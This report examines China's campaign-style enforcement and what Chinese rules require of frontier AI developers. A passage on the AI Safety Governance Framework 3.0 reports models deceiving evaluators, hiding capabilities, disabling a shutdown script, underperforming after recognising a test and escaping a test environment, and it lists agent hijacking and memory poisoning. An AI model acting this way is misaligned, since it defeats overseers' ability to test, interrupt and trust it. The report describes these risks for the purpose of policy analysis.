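# Campaign-Style Enforcement in China and the Safety Behavior of Frontier AI Developers

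## What campaign-style enforcement is and how a campaign runs

Campaign-style enforcement means enforcing rules through time-limited drives, ordered by the central authorities, that concentrate staff and political attention on one problem. Chinese regulators have used it against smog, unsafe food, illegal online content and apps that collect too much personal data. Since 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of internet content and public AI services, has included AI in its yearly internet campaigns. These campaigns now cover the companies that train the country's most capable general-purpose models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Most research on whether such drives change firms' behavior permanently looks at older areas of regulation, such as pollution control. The question matters for AI because a developer has to do much of its safety work when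 no campaign is running.

Routine enforcement is the ordinary, continuous inspection and sanctioning that the responsible agency does by itself between campaigns. The Stanford sociologist Zhou, in *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, treats the two as rival ways of running the same bureaucracy. In routine mode, each office keeps to its own field and procedures, while in a campaign superiors push work across departmental boundaries, rush it, and punish violations more harshly than usual. *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016), a handbook chapter on Chinese regulation, describes long lax periods, with few inspections, weak sanctions and a lot of influence for the regulated firms, alternating with short coercive periods in which the firms have much less influence. The legal scholar Feng (2019), in *Reflections on China's Campaign-Style Environmental Governance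 and the Way Forward*, includes public and media involvement in the definition of a campaign.

None of this is peculiar to China. A police force that doubles its drink-driving checks over Christmas is doing something similar, and van Rooij (2005), in *China's War on Graft*, found likenesses between Chinese anti-corruption campaigns and American legal reactions to crisis. The difference is one of degree, in how many agencies join in and how fast they move. The US Federal Trade Commission takes 294 days on average to complete an investigation under the children's privacy law, according to Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance*. In China's app-privacy campaigns, a provider caught with a violation typically gets five working days to fix it. (An investigation and a repair deadline are different things, so this is only a rough comparison.)

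### From the central notice to the published totals

The app-privacy campaigns are a good case to follow step by step because the official notices are public and Jing and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who had been subject to the campaigns.

A campaign starts with a notice from the central authorities. On October 31, 2019, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2019) wrote to its provincial offices, its technical academy and the national internet association to announce a "special action". The ministry listed eight problems it wanted to eliminate, including apps collecting personal data without consent, refusing to run unless the user grants irrelevant permissions, and making accounts hard to delete. It said it would check both the companies that provide apps and the app stores that distribute them. It also enlisted the stores in enforcement by telling them to review their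 own catalogs and remove any app whose owner refused to fix it. Three years later, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (2022) gave app platforms a similar duty in its own campaign.

Firms then had until November 10 to inspect themselves. From November 11 to 30, the ministry had outside testing agencies run technical checks on a sample of apps, mainly widely downloaded ones for everyday use. In pollution campaigns, inspection teams visit factories at this stage, but software can be checked remotely. The period from December 1 to 20 was for dealing with offenders. Sanctions could escalate from an order to correct to public naming, removal from app stores, and loss of the app's access services. Firms that received administrative penalties could also be put on a list of badly run or dishonest telecom businesses. The plan ran for fifty days from notice to close.

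In practice, the campaign ran past its closing date. *Ministry warns 15 apps of store removal over violations* (Sun, 2020) reports that on January 8, 2020, nearly three weeks after the official end, the ministry named 15 apps that had still not corrected their violations, including Luckin Coffee's, and gave them until January 17. The closing date in a notice is therefore a rough guide to when the pressure stops. Large companies can be named too, and *Beijing orders fresh batch of apps* (Deng) describes a later list of 38 apps, some of them run by Tencent and Alibaba.

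A second drive followed in July 2020. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's notice, *工业和信息化部纵深推进APP侵犯用户权益专项整治行动* (2020), set a numerical target typical of campaigns, calling for 400,000 mainstream apps to be tested by December 10. The ministry also wanted a national testing platform in use by the end of August and told provincial offices to submit leads to it by the 15th of each month. A firm that failed its first check would have five working days to fix the problems. The ministry would name the firm, remove its app or penalize it only if it failed again.

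The engineers remember a different order. In their account, the government picks a batch of apps every month or two, favoring those with many users, has them tested, and immediately publishes the names of the violators. The app stores then pass on the test reports, and the five days begin. If the corrected version fails a second review, the stores take the app down. On paper, public naming is the penalty for not fixing a problem, but the engineers describe it as happening before the company has a chance to fix anything. This matters a lot to a company that worries about its reputation, because it can't fix the problem quietly.

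A campaign ends with totals. Jing and colleagues report that by June 2022 the ministry had reviewed more than 3.22 million apps and had at least 3,000 removed, about one in a thousand. Such figures measure how busy the regulator was, not how much less data the surviving apps collect. Luo Xusheng, a legal scholar cited by Feng, complained as early as 2005 that campaigns come with momentum and figures but no lasting mechanism. The ministry seems to have been aware of this problem, since it ended its 2019 notice by asking everyone involved to use the drive to build a "long-term mechanism".

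### Why the state keeps using campaigns

The best-known explanation for campaigns is a scarcity of resources. Wang Huning, then teaching at Fudan University and later a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, argued in 1990 that states turn to campaigns because they have too few resources to meet the demands of governing a huge society. On this view, how a state regulates depends mainly on its resources and little on anyone's preferences. Chang Jiwen, of the State Council's Development Research Center, made much the same argument about environmental policy in 2017. This account of both arguments relies on Feng's review. Chang also warned that strict inspections had already produced most of the gains they could, and that further progress needed new technology and a different economic base. If leaders set unattainable goals, he said, they would push local governments into crude blanket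 measures.

Scarcity fits the app case well, since there are millions of apps and few people able to test them. A simple shortage of staff is a less convincing explanation, because authorities dismissed more than 300,000 unqualified enforcement personnel in a clean-up that began in March 2025 (Yang, 2026, *China curbs excessive policing of enterprises*). Inspectors were evidently not scarce everywhere, but there may have been too few competent inspectors, and too few willing to act against a firm that the local government likes.

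That second shortage also helps explain the campaigns. Li Ganjie, a former environment minister, blamed them on local leaders' neglect in normal times, when they chased growth and tax revenue and their environmental bureaus could only ignore violations. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2025) finds, from confidential government records on individual firms, that before the central environmental inspections began, economically influential firms broke more environmental standards yet received fewer penalties. More inspectors under the same local leaders would probably not have helped much.

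A weak agency needs someone powerful behind it. The Beijing economist Hu Xingdou, in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese officials in Guizhou told to fight pollution or forget about promotion*, called environmental departments "toothless tigers" in their dealings with local officials, able to do little more than fine certain companies. In *Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance*, Liu, Lo and colleagues (2015) proposed a model in which a campaign both mobilizes resources and redistributes power, making it clear for a while whose orders count. They examined the model using China's energy-saving and emission-cutting drive of 2006 to 2010.

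Zhou adds that the center lacks information, because it governs through a long chain of officials who know more than it does and have reasons to underreport trouble. His main example is a campaign in 1768 against a rebellion that turned out not to exist. Rumors of sorcerers stealing souls had spread through southern China, and local magistrates sensibly judged the cases to be isolated. The Qianlong emperor suspected a hidden rebellion and a cover-up, and pushed the whole bureaucracy to hunt for the rebels' leaders. By November it was clear that he was wrong, and he called off the hunt, but many officials had already been severely punished.

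Zhou expects campaigns in three situations: a crisis that routine cannot handle, a crisis that exposes failures in the routine, or a policy change that existing routines don't suit. *Campaign-style law enforcement in China*, a study of anti-crime drives, gives political causes as well as administrative ones. It traces the drives partly to the failure of routine policing, but also to moral panics that political elites engineer and to those elites' long-standing belief in heavy penalties. These political causes are hard to reconcile with Wang's claim that preferences play no role.

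### Who answers to whom

A local regulator in China typically answers to two authorities. Its ministry in Beijing sets the rules for its field, while the government and Communist Party committee of its own city or county have a large say over its budget and staff. The party committee ranks highest locally, and its secretary can give orders to every office in the area. An environmental bureau employee quoted in *Local Governance in China* made this point when discussing who should be sent to swim in the local river: "The one who should go swim is the party secretary", not the head of the environmental bureau.

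A campaign works by making superiors' wishes clear to the officials below them, including the party secretary. Officials' careers depend largely on their superiors' judgment. Zhou argues that this makes them cautious and keen to avoid responsibility day to day, but that once they know what a superior wants, they do it eagerly, often to excess, because that is how they get noticed.

A campaign also changes what counts in an official's evaluation. According to The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024), which draws on the political scientists Kevin O'Brien and Li Lianjiang, local officials face "hard" targets, which are binding and measurable, and "soft" ones, which are neither, and they put the hard ones first. Some targets work as vetoes, so missing one cancels everything else the official has achieved. For a long time, economic growth was often such a target. Local leaders began to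 take pollution seriously when the central government wrote binding limits for sulfur dioxide and water pollution into its plan for 2006 to 2010. The weighting is still changing. Chen (2026), in *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets*, describes a five-month campaign to make officials care less about growth alone.

Very hard targets can lead officials to give up. *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*, published by Stanford's China economy center (SCCEI), summarizes a working paper on a reform of the veto system. The reform reduced major accidents from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022. But officials who had already had a failure stopped trying across all their duties, because they could no longer gain from doing well elsewhere.

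The opposite reaction is overkill. Li Ganjie described local governments that did little for years and then, with inspections looming, closed compliant factories along with the polluters, shut small restaurants and removed stoves from people's homes. Feng has some sympathy for these governments, because they cannot rebuild a region's industry in a season, the center's target is not negotiable, and a blanket shutdown at least produces a number in time. Hebei province tried to soften this approach with a "positive list" of 1,640 companies and projects that would be exempt from shutdowns, output limits, checks and other disturbance during smog emergencies. To get on the list, a company had to meet emission standards and other strict conditions, and the province revised the list every six months. Compliance therefore protected the companies on the list, which it does not do in an indiscriminate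 shutdown.

### One-off, repeated and regularized campaigns

The ministry continued its app drive after early 2020, launching further rounds in July 2020, July 2021 and February 2023. Each round added new problems to the old list. Jing and colleagues therefore treat the four campaigns as one continuing effort rather than separate bursts of pressure.

Campaigns can recur without becoming a permanent institution. Shen and colleagues use the term "regularized campaign" for enforcement waves that recur on a known cycle, with standing rules and staff, so that firms and local officials can expect the next one. Their example is the central environmental inspections. The app campaigns were only partly regularized. They acquired a permanent testing platform and produced 36 public lists of offenders, but the gaps between launches were roughly nine, twelve and nineteen months, too irregular for companies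 to predict the next launch. Qinglang ("Clear and Bright"), the CAC's series of internet campaigns, runs every year, though its subjects change. Regularity may also have a drawback, since Zhou expects campaigns that blend into routine to lose some of their power to mobilize.

Beijing has recently tried to restrict campaign-style enforcement. On December 30, 2024, the State Council General Office's *国务院办公厅关于严格规范涉企行政检查的意见* (2024), a directive on company inspections, listed "campaign-style inspection" among the abuses to be stopped. Agencies may still order special inspections to address a pressing problem in one region or sector, but they must limit the scope and duration, stay within a yearly cap, get the plan approved at a higher level and publish it. If the potential harm is serious and urgent, they may act first and amend the plan promptly. The directive also bans on-site visits wherever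 paperwork, shared data or remote monitoring would be enough, so agencies can still do the kind of screening used on apps.

The government then enforced this restraint with a campaign. The clean-up Yang describes is a "nationwide special operation" that has handled more than 66,000 tip-offs and published its totals. Inspections fell 34 percent in a year, and the share that turned up a problem rose by nearly 19 percentage points. Hu Weilie, the vice-minister of justice, insisted that standards would stay strict where public health and safety are at stake. Yang's examples are food and drugs, workplace safety and environmental protection, and do not include AI.

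## What Chinese rules require of frontier AI developers

During a campaign, inspectors who find something worrying at an AI company can penalize it only if it has broken a binding rule. China has no general AI law, so the binding rules come from measures that ministries have issued one at a time since 2023, each covering a particular kind of service. These measures mostly concern content that reaches the public. Officials have also written about models that deceive their testers or escape human control, but mainly in advisory documents.

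### The 2023 measures and the models outside them

The main text is still the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The CAC and six other agencies issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 4 prohibits output that incites subversion, damages the national image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. Providers must also take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms and choose training data, and they must respect intellectual property and trade secrets.

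Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The CAC added this exemption after public comments on its April 2023 draft. The law firm Han Kun thought the exemption greatly lightened the compliance burden at the research stage (*平衡与发展*, 2023).

The exemption is large for a frontier developer. The developer doesn't have to file a model that it uses only to write its own code and run its experiments, or one that it sells only to customers abroad. It can use a new model internally for months before the measures apply. Some of the dangers that most worry safety researchers can arise during those months, such as theft of the model or the model acting on its own inside the company's systems.

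The measures apply less clearly to open weights. They regulate services, and the accompanying national standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A file of weights posted for download is neither, although the "etc." could be read to include it. In practice, the best-known Chinese developers also run a chatbot or a paid interface on the models they publish, so they have to file anyway. Filing gives the regulator no control over copies that others have already downloaded and modified. China also introduced export controls on AI in October 2026, which *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, described as "not the end of open weight".

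### Filing and its tests

The duty that matters most in practice is in Article 17 of the measures, which requires a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. Any general-purpose chatbot probably meets that description, while a narrow industrial tool may not. The law firm Han Kun (2023) described the assessment and the filing as the core regulatory requirements for such products in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

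In practice, filing works more like a license than a notification. The provider sends its provincial cyberspace office a self-assessment, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for annotating data. The office tests the model and passes the file to the central CAC, which issues a filing number if it is satisfied. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a lighter local procedure called registration. The CAC publishes lists of filed services, and apps must display the name and number of the model they use, so anyone can check whether it has been filed. App stores can also help with enforcement, as they did in the privacy campaigns. Han Kun noted that one leading store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-type apps in July 2023 because they lacked the required license.

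Since November 2025 the tests have followed a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine discrimination, five commercial violations and seven the rights of other people. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical or financial services.

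| What the tester checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs, against all 31 risks | Bank of 2,000 questions | At least 90% of sampled outputs free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500 questions | At least 95% refused (2024 predecessor document) |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500 questions | No more than 5% refused (2024 predecessor document) |
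| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The two refusal thresholds in the table come from the technical document that the standards committee published in February 2024 and later used as the basis for the standard. The other figures come from the standard. Under the standard, providers should also not use any data source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and refresh the question banks monthly.

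The set of questions that a model should answer is meant to stop providers from passing with a model that refuses everything. The questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a chatbot that refuses to respond whenever a user mentions Chinese history would fail.

The list of 31 risks has no entry for help with cyberattacks, help with weapons, or a model acting outside human control. A catch-all entry for "other content prohibited by laws" might cover bomb instructions, but nothing directs testers to look for them. Even if the list covered these dangers, the 90 percent pass mark would be too low. It allows one in ten sampled outputs to contain a listed problem, which may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but even one usable recipe for a pathogen would be too many.

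The tests cover the model itself as well as the filters around it. The 90 percent requirement applies to "original content that is directly output by the model", before any further processing. This matters for open weights because a company's filters stay on its servers when somebody downloads the model.

The standard has modest legal force. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, and the appendix containing the question counts is "for reference". But the introduction describes the standard as supporting filing, registration and testing, so a provider that ignored it would have to persuade its provincial office some other way. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax are among the organizations that drafted it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that anyone can enforce its stricter provisions amid "cutthroat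 competition and rapid model iteration".

Those doubts apply most to what happens after filing. Under the standard, providers should monitor their models continuously, check regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior), and repeat the safety assessment in-house after important updates. A company that releases a new version every few weeks does most of this without outside supervision. If it stops, the regulator may not notice until something goes wrong or the next inspection takes place.

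### Labels and AI companions

Two later sets of rules add more visible duties. The *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, issued by the CAC and three other agencies, took effect on September 1, 2025, and require two kinds of label. An explicit label is something a person can see or hear, such as text on an image or a spoken notice in an audio clip. An implicit label is file metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service that produced it. Platforms must check uploaded files for this metadata and warn viewers when they find it. A provider may supply a copy without the explicit label if a user asks for one, but it must make the user's responsibilities clear and keep a record for at least six months.

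A mandatory technical standard, designated "GB" rather than "GB/T", came into force on the same day and specifies how to apply the labels. This requirement is unusually firm for Chinese AI regulation, perhaps because compliance is simple to define. An inspector can generate an image, then check its corner for the visible label and its metadata for the hidden one.

The companion-AI measures are harder to check and cover fewer firms. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the December 2025 draft covered human-like AI in general, but the final version applies only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and expressly excludes tutoring bots and productivity assistants. That probably leaves out most of what DeepSeek or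 Moonshot AI sells. The measures matter more to MiniMax, which trains general-purpose models and also runs the companion app Xingye.

Covered services must offer different modes for different age groups of minors, get parental consent for users under 14, and never provide minors with a "virtual partner" or virtual relative. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation if a user appeared suicidal. The final measures instead require "necessary intervention measures", including providing assistance and reaching a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI interprets the changes as dropping duties that companies could hardly have met at scale while strengthening protections for children.

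The draft also required any service with one million registered users, or 100,000 monthly active users, to carry out a security assessment and report it to the provincial cyberspace office. Concordia AI does not list these thresholds among the provisions that changed. They are low for a consumer app in China, and a popular companion service could cross them within weeks of launch.

### Fines, suspensions and the amended Cybersecurity Law

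The 2023 measures contain no fines of their own. The April 2023 draft would have allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and the permanent termination of a service, but the CAC removed both from the final text (PwC 2023). Under Article 21, the regulator first applies existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. If those laws don't cover a violation, it can warn the provider, criticize it publicly and order a correction. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend the service.

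The size of a fine therefore depends on which other law the company has broken. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, it can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. Under the Cybersecurity Law, a network operator that failed to stop the spread of prohibited content faced a fine of at most 500,000 yuan until an amendment took effect on January 1, 2026. The maximum is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) where the consequences are especially serious, and the authorities can also close the app or revoke the company's licenses.

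The amendment raised the penalties for existing violations but created no new violations for frontier AI. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* took the article as a sign of continued policy attention. The article does not require developers to test models, report incidents or keep model weights secure, so it gives inspectors nothing to enforce.

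Even a fine of 10 million yuan is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Suspension is a bigger threat, since users of a closed chatbot can switch to a rival the same day. Suspension matters less to a developer that earns its money abroad or gives its models away.

### Ethics review before a project starts

One binding duty applies inside the company before release. On April 2, 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued measures on AI ethics review. According to Concordia AI, the measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The draft had asked for a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped those words. An institution can also pay a service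 center to do the review, but the same center may not conduct both reviews of a project.

A committee could ask whether a planned model might help somebody build a weapon, even if the company never meant to offer it to the public, but it might not. Two state-backed institutes still have to write the supporting standards on how to assess risks and what reviewers need to know. Until they do, an inspector can confirm that a committee exists and has kept minutes but has little basis for judging its decisions, so a company could satisfy the inspector with a committee that approves everything.

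### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The government addresses frontier risks most directly in the third edition of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which has no legal force. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drew up this edition under the CAC's guidance and published it on September 14, 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

Official concerns changed quickly across the three editions. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) describes the 2024 edition as more of a "declaration", in which AI escaping human control was an extreme scenario involving self-awareness. The 2025 edition responded to the spread of open models and to models trained to reason at length. But it kept what Carnegie Endowment (2025) called an "unwavering focus" on information content.

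TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns, in its Chinese text, that models may "actively deceive evaluators" and "hide their real capabilities". It now cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performed worse after recognizing a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 concludes that such behavior threatens both people's ability to control and interrupt a system and the validity of safety evaluations. This is a problem for any regulator that relies on testing, because a model that can recognize a test may pass it without being safe.

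The preface goes further and says AI is already showing signs of improving itself in an accelerating loop. TC260 calls for vigilance about whether AI's development will outrun human foresight and control. One of the framework's five principles is to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". TC260 also wants researchers to develop common standards for dealing with catastrophic risks. Yet the same chapter calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", so a company under commercial pressure can also find support in the document for putting innovation first.

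Agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by using software tools, get a section of their own and a separate appendix on risk management. TC260 sorts their risks by where the failure occurs:

- **Identity and permissions:** somebody steals an agent's credentials, or the agent has more access than its task needs.
- **Planning:** the agent misunderstands its instructions, or an attacker redirects it to another goal.
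- **Tools:** a tool or plug-in that the agent calls is malicious or returns corrupted data.
- **Memory:** somebody plants false information in what the agent stores, or steals it.

A later passage warns that an agent might attack a computer system to finish a legitimate task. TC260 had already published a 90-page report on agents that identified 11 threats and proposed eight standards. Concordia AI expects a general standard on agent security to come first. Such a standard could give inspectors something to check, as GB/T 45654 did for chatbots.

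The framework is fairly even-handed on open weights. TC260 notes that outsiders can hardly audit a closed model because its developer designs the safeguards alone and keeps the rules opaque. With an open model, users can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television transcript, refers to red lines in the framework for downloading and using open models. Such limits apply to the people who use the weights and do not settle whether the developer should have published them.

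The framework also has a chapter of safety guidelines, beginning with model research and development. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, describes the intended testing system. Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks, with testing continuing as the technology changes. On the same page, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical center attached to the CAC, says that routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards still urgently needs to be put in place, so by his account the routine checks on developers between campaigns are incomplete.

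The framework matters even though nobody can be fined for ignoring it. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a standard for assessing companies. A company that expects to deal with the CAC again at its next filing has reason to take it seriously. But the framework covers so much, from faulty chips to emotional dependence on robots, that a company could follow a large part of it without testing for deception.

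Not all state bodies treat loss of control as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That assessment predates Framework 3.0, and a state-backed tester has since added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark.

### Company promises and draft laws

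Chinese developers have also made promises that go beyond their legal duties. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organized by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release (red-teaming), protect their data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and support research on frontier safety. The commitments do not specify a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model.

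The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which governments and companies announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, require signatories to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. Signatories also agreed to publish a framework explaining how they would stay below that point, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below it. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories, and MiniMax joined later. No Chinese regulator can enforce either set of promises, but if a company has published a framework, outsiders can compare its conduct with it.

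A general AI law could turn some of this into binding duties. Scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law have each proposed one, and a group from Nanjing University proposed a third in April 2026. Concordia AI describes the Nanjing draft as by far the shortest, at 13 pages compared with about 30 for each of the others. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short basic law, with separate statutes for risk regulation, innovation and the public sector. The draft would ban uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Its high-risk category includes systems used in critical infrastructure, courts and health care, and those whose capacity for mass dissemination or automated decisions might cause systemic risk. Developers, providers, deployers and users would each have separate obligations.

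None of the three drafts comes from the legislature. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a comprehensive law, warning that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. One also argued that "conditions are not ripe". In October, Concordia AI was still covering drafts by experts.

Courts have begun to fill part of the gap. In a case publicized in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim from a man whom a chatbot had misinformed about a university campus. The chatbot had offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the offer did not bind the company and that ordinary fault liability applied, not the stricter liability for defective products. It found the company not at fault because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable technical steps to reduce them. If other courts follow this reasoning, documented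 precautions will protect developers in lawsuits as well as in inspections. But the case concerned a wrong answer to one person, so it offers little guidance on liability when a model helps an attacker shut down a hospital.

### Which duties an inspector can check from outside

The State Council now bars on-site visits where remote monitoring would do, so an AI campaign is easiest to build around duties that an inspector can check with an ordinary user account. Under GB/T 45654, assessors check some items this way, by typing test questions into the service, but for others they have to read internal records, sample the training data or interview the person in charge.

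| Duty | Legal force | Can an inspector check it from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep prohibited content out of answers | Binding (2023 measures) | Yes, by asking questions |
| File before offering a public chatbot | Binding for services that can influence public opinion | Yes, from the public lists and displayed numbers |
| Meet the output and refusal pass marks | Recommended standard, used in filing | Mostly; tests of raw output may need the company's help |
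| Screen training data and record its sources | Binding in general terms; figures come from the recommended standard | No, this needs records and data samples |
| Reassess the model after important updates | Recommended standard | No, though repeated testing may reveal a decline |
| Label AI-generated content | Binding, with a mandatory technical standard | Yes, from the content and its metadata |
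| Protect minors on companion services | Binding (2026 measures) | Partly, with test accounts |
| Review the ethics of projects before they start | Binding (2026 measures) | No, this needs committee records |
| Guard against deception, loss of control and unsafe agents | Guidance (Framework 3.0) | Partly; a model may behave differently under test |
| Red-team models before release | Voluntary commitment | Only if the company publishes the results |
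| Hold back a model whose risks are intolerable | Voluntary commitment (Seoul signatories) | No, unless the company discloses its decision |

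## Three views of how campaigns change firms' behavior

A campaign can probably get an AI company to label its images within weeks. It is harder to predict whether the company will still label them carefully two years later, and scholars of Chinese regulation disagree about how firms behave after a campaign ends. Some think the effects fade when officials turn to something else. Others think a campaign can change behavior permanently if the central government designs it well. A third group thinks firms do learn something lasting, but mostly how to protect themselves from the government. Nearly all of this research concerns factories and internet platforms. Only the third view has a proponent who has applied it to AI, so applying the other two to AI developers is an extrapolation.

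### Why the effects might fade

Normally, the levels of the Chinese state are fairly loosely connected, and a county office can take its time carrying out an instruction from Beijing. Zhou argues that a campaign temporarily turns them into a "tightly-coupled system", in which officials drop their usual habits and respond to the top immediately. Leaders do this through loud propaganda and harsh, often arbitrary penalties.

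Leaders can't keep a campaign up for long. Officials under this pressure tend to go too far, and some use the campaign to settle scores. The Qianlong emperor, who ordered the 1768 hunt for rebels, complained that all his officials rushed to be lenient if he was lenient in one or two cases, and rushed to be strict if he was strict. Zhou thinks such problems eventually force leaders back to routine administration. In his account, a campaign mainly resets the limits of what the center will tolerate from local officials, who bend central policy all the time. He doubts that campaigns are meant to eliminate the behavior they punish.

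Zhou's argument is about officials, but it fairly clearly implies that a firm with a protector in local government can expect to get that protector back. The political scientist van der Kamp makes this argument about mass factory shutdowns in *Clean Air at What Cost?* A shutdown order bypasses the officials who shield polluters but doesn't reform those officials, so they can go back to shielding polluters when it ends. Months later the factories are running again, and output sometimes surges.

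In *Governance by uncertainty* (2023), based partly on interviews with 35 business representatives, van der Kamp found that some factories had learned to plan for this. Plants in northern China used the weeks they were forced to shut down to repair their equipment. When the ban ended, they produced as much as they could, knowing that local officials would have moved on to another issue. The campaign probably only postponed much of the pollution it appeared to prevent.

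Campaigns may also damage the routine enforcement that has to keep firms compliant afterwards. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the province where Zhou did his fieldwork sent large numbers of officials from its own offices into every township in the areas around the capital to keep order, and counties sent theirs into the villages. For several months, these officials' normal work presumably fell to others or went undone. Li describes a similar problem with the Communist Party's rural mass movements in *Mass Movements and Rural Governance in Communist China*. The movements achieved things quickly, but they weakened routine administration, and the party had trouble making the achievements permanent. They also involved class struggle, so they resemble app inspections only distantly.

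One remedy is to give the center more control over enforcement all year round, but this may not be enough. In *Centralizing Trends and Pollution Law Enforcement in China*, van Rooij, Zhu and colleagues found that as China moved in that direction, enforcement became stricter and more frequent but had only minor effects on pollution. This is a good reason not to treat a rising number of fines as evidence that the problem is shrinking.

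A campaign might lead to laws that outlast it. *Rule of Law with Chinese Characteristics* (Biddulph, Cooney and Zhu, 2012) starts from the premise that people and firms widely ignore the law and that this periodically leads to social crises. It examines the role of campaigns in lawmaking, mainly through a drive from 2004 to 2007 against employers who failed to pay wages. If a campaign exposes a gap in the law and the government fills it, inspectors can enforce the new law in later years. That could matter for AI, where the binding rules have large gaps. But somebody still has to enforce the new law between campaigns, so a skeptic would say that the enforcement problem remains.

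The fading view suggests that an AI developer would assign engineers to work on labels, prohibited answers and unfiled services during a Qinglang drive, then return them to building products once the drive ended and the next year's list of subjects changed. The first duties to lapse would be those that outsiders can't see, such as repeating the safety assessment after each model update. The provincial cyberspace office could in principle catch this, but it belongs to a province that may be counting on its AI companies for growth, much as other provinces once counted on their steel mills.

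The analogy with factories is imperfect. A factory saves money every day it leaves its filters off, so pollution returns easily. Software that labels each image costs little to run once someone has written it, and removing it would take effort. If the fading view applies to AI, it is more likely to apply to work that needs skilled people every week, such as attacking a new model to find its weaknesses.

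### How a campaign could leave lasting compliance

Organizations often adopt a policy on paper and carry on as before. Institutional theorists call this decoupling, and Liu and colleagues built their model of campaigns around how to reverse it. They argue that decoupling happens because efficiency and legitimacy conflict. For example, a city government may need to show Beijing that it is saving energy while its budget depends on factories that use a lot of it. The easy solution is to announce the policy and leave the factories alone.

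A campaign can address this conflict in two ways. It can mobilize resources, for example by paying part of the cost of compliance, so that local governments and firms lose less by cooperating. It can also redistribute power by giving the normally weak environmental bureau the party leadership's backing. In van der Kamp's examples, electricity agencies that usually ignore the bureau agree to cut off a polluter's power, and business bureaus that usually protect such firms refuse them licenses.

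Liu and colleagues concluded that campaigns can improve compliance when they both offer policy incentives and establish a clear order of authority. They do not claim that every burst of inspections will work. Their conclusion is also about getting firms to start complying, and showing that firms will continue afterwards requires a further argument.

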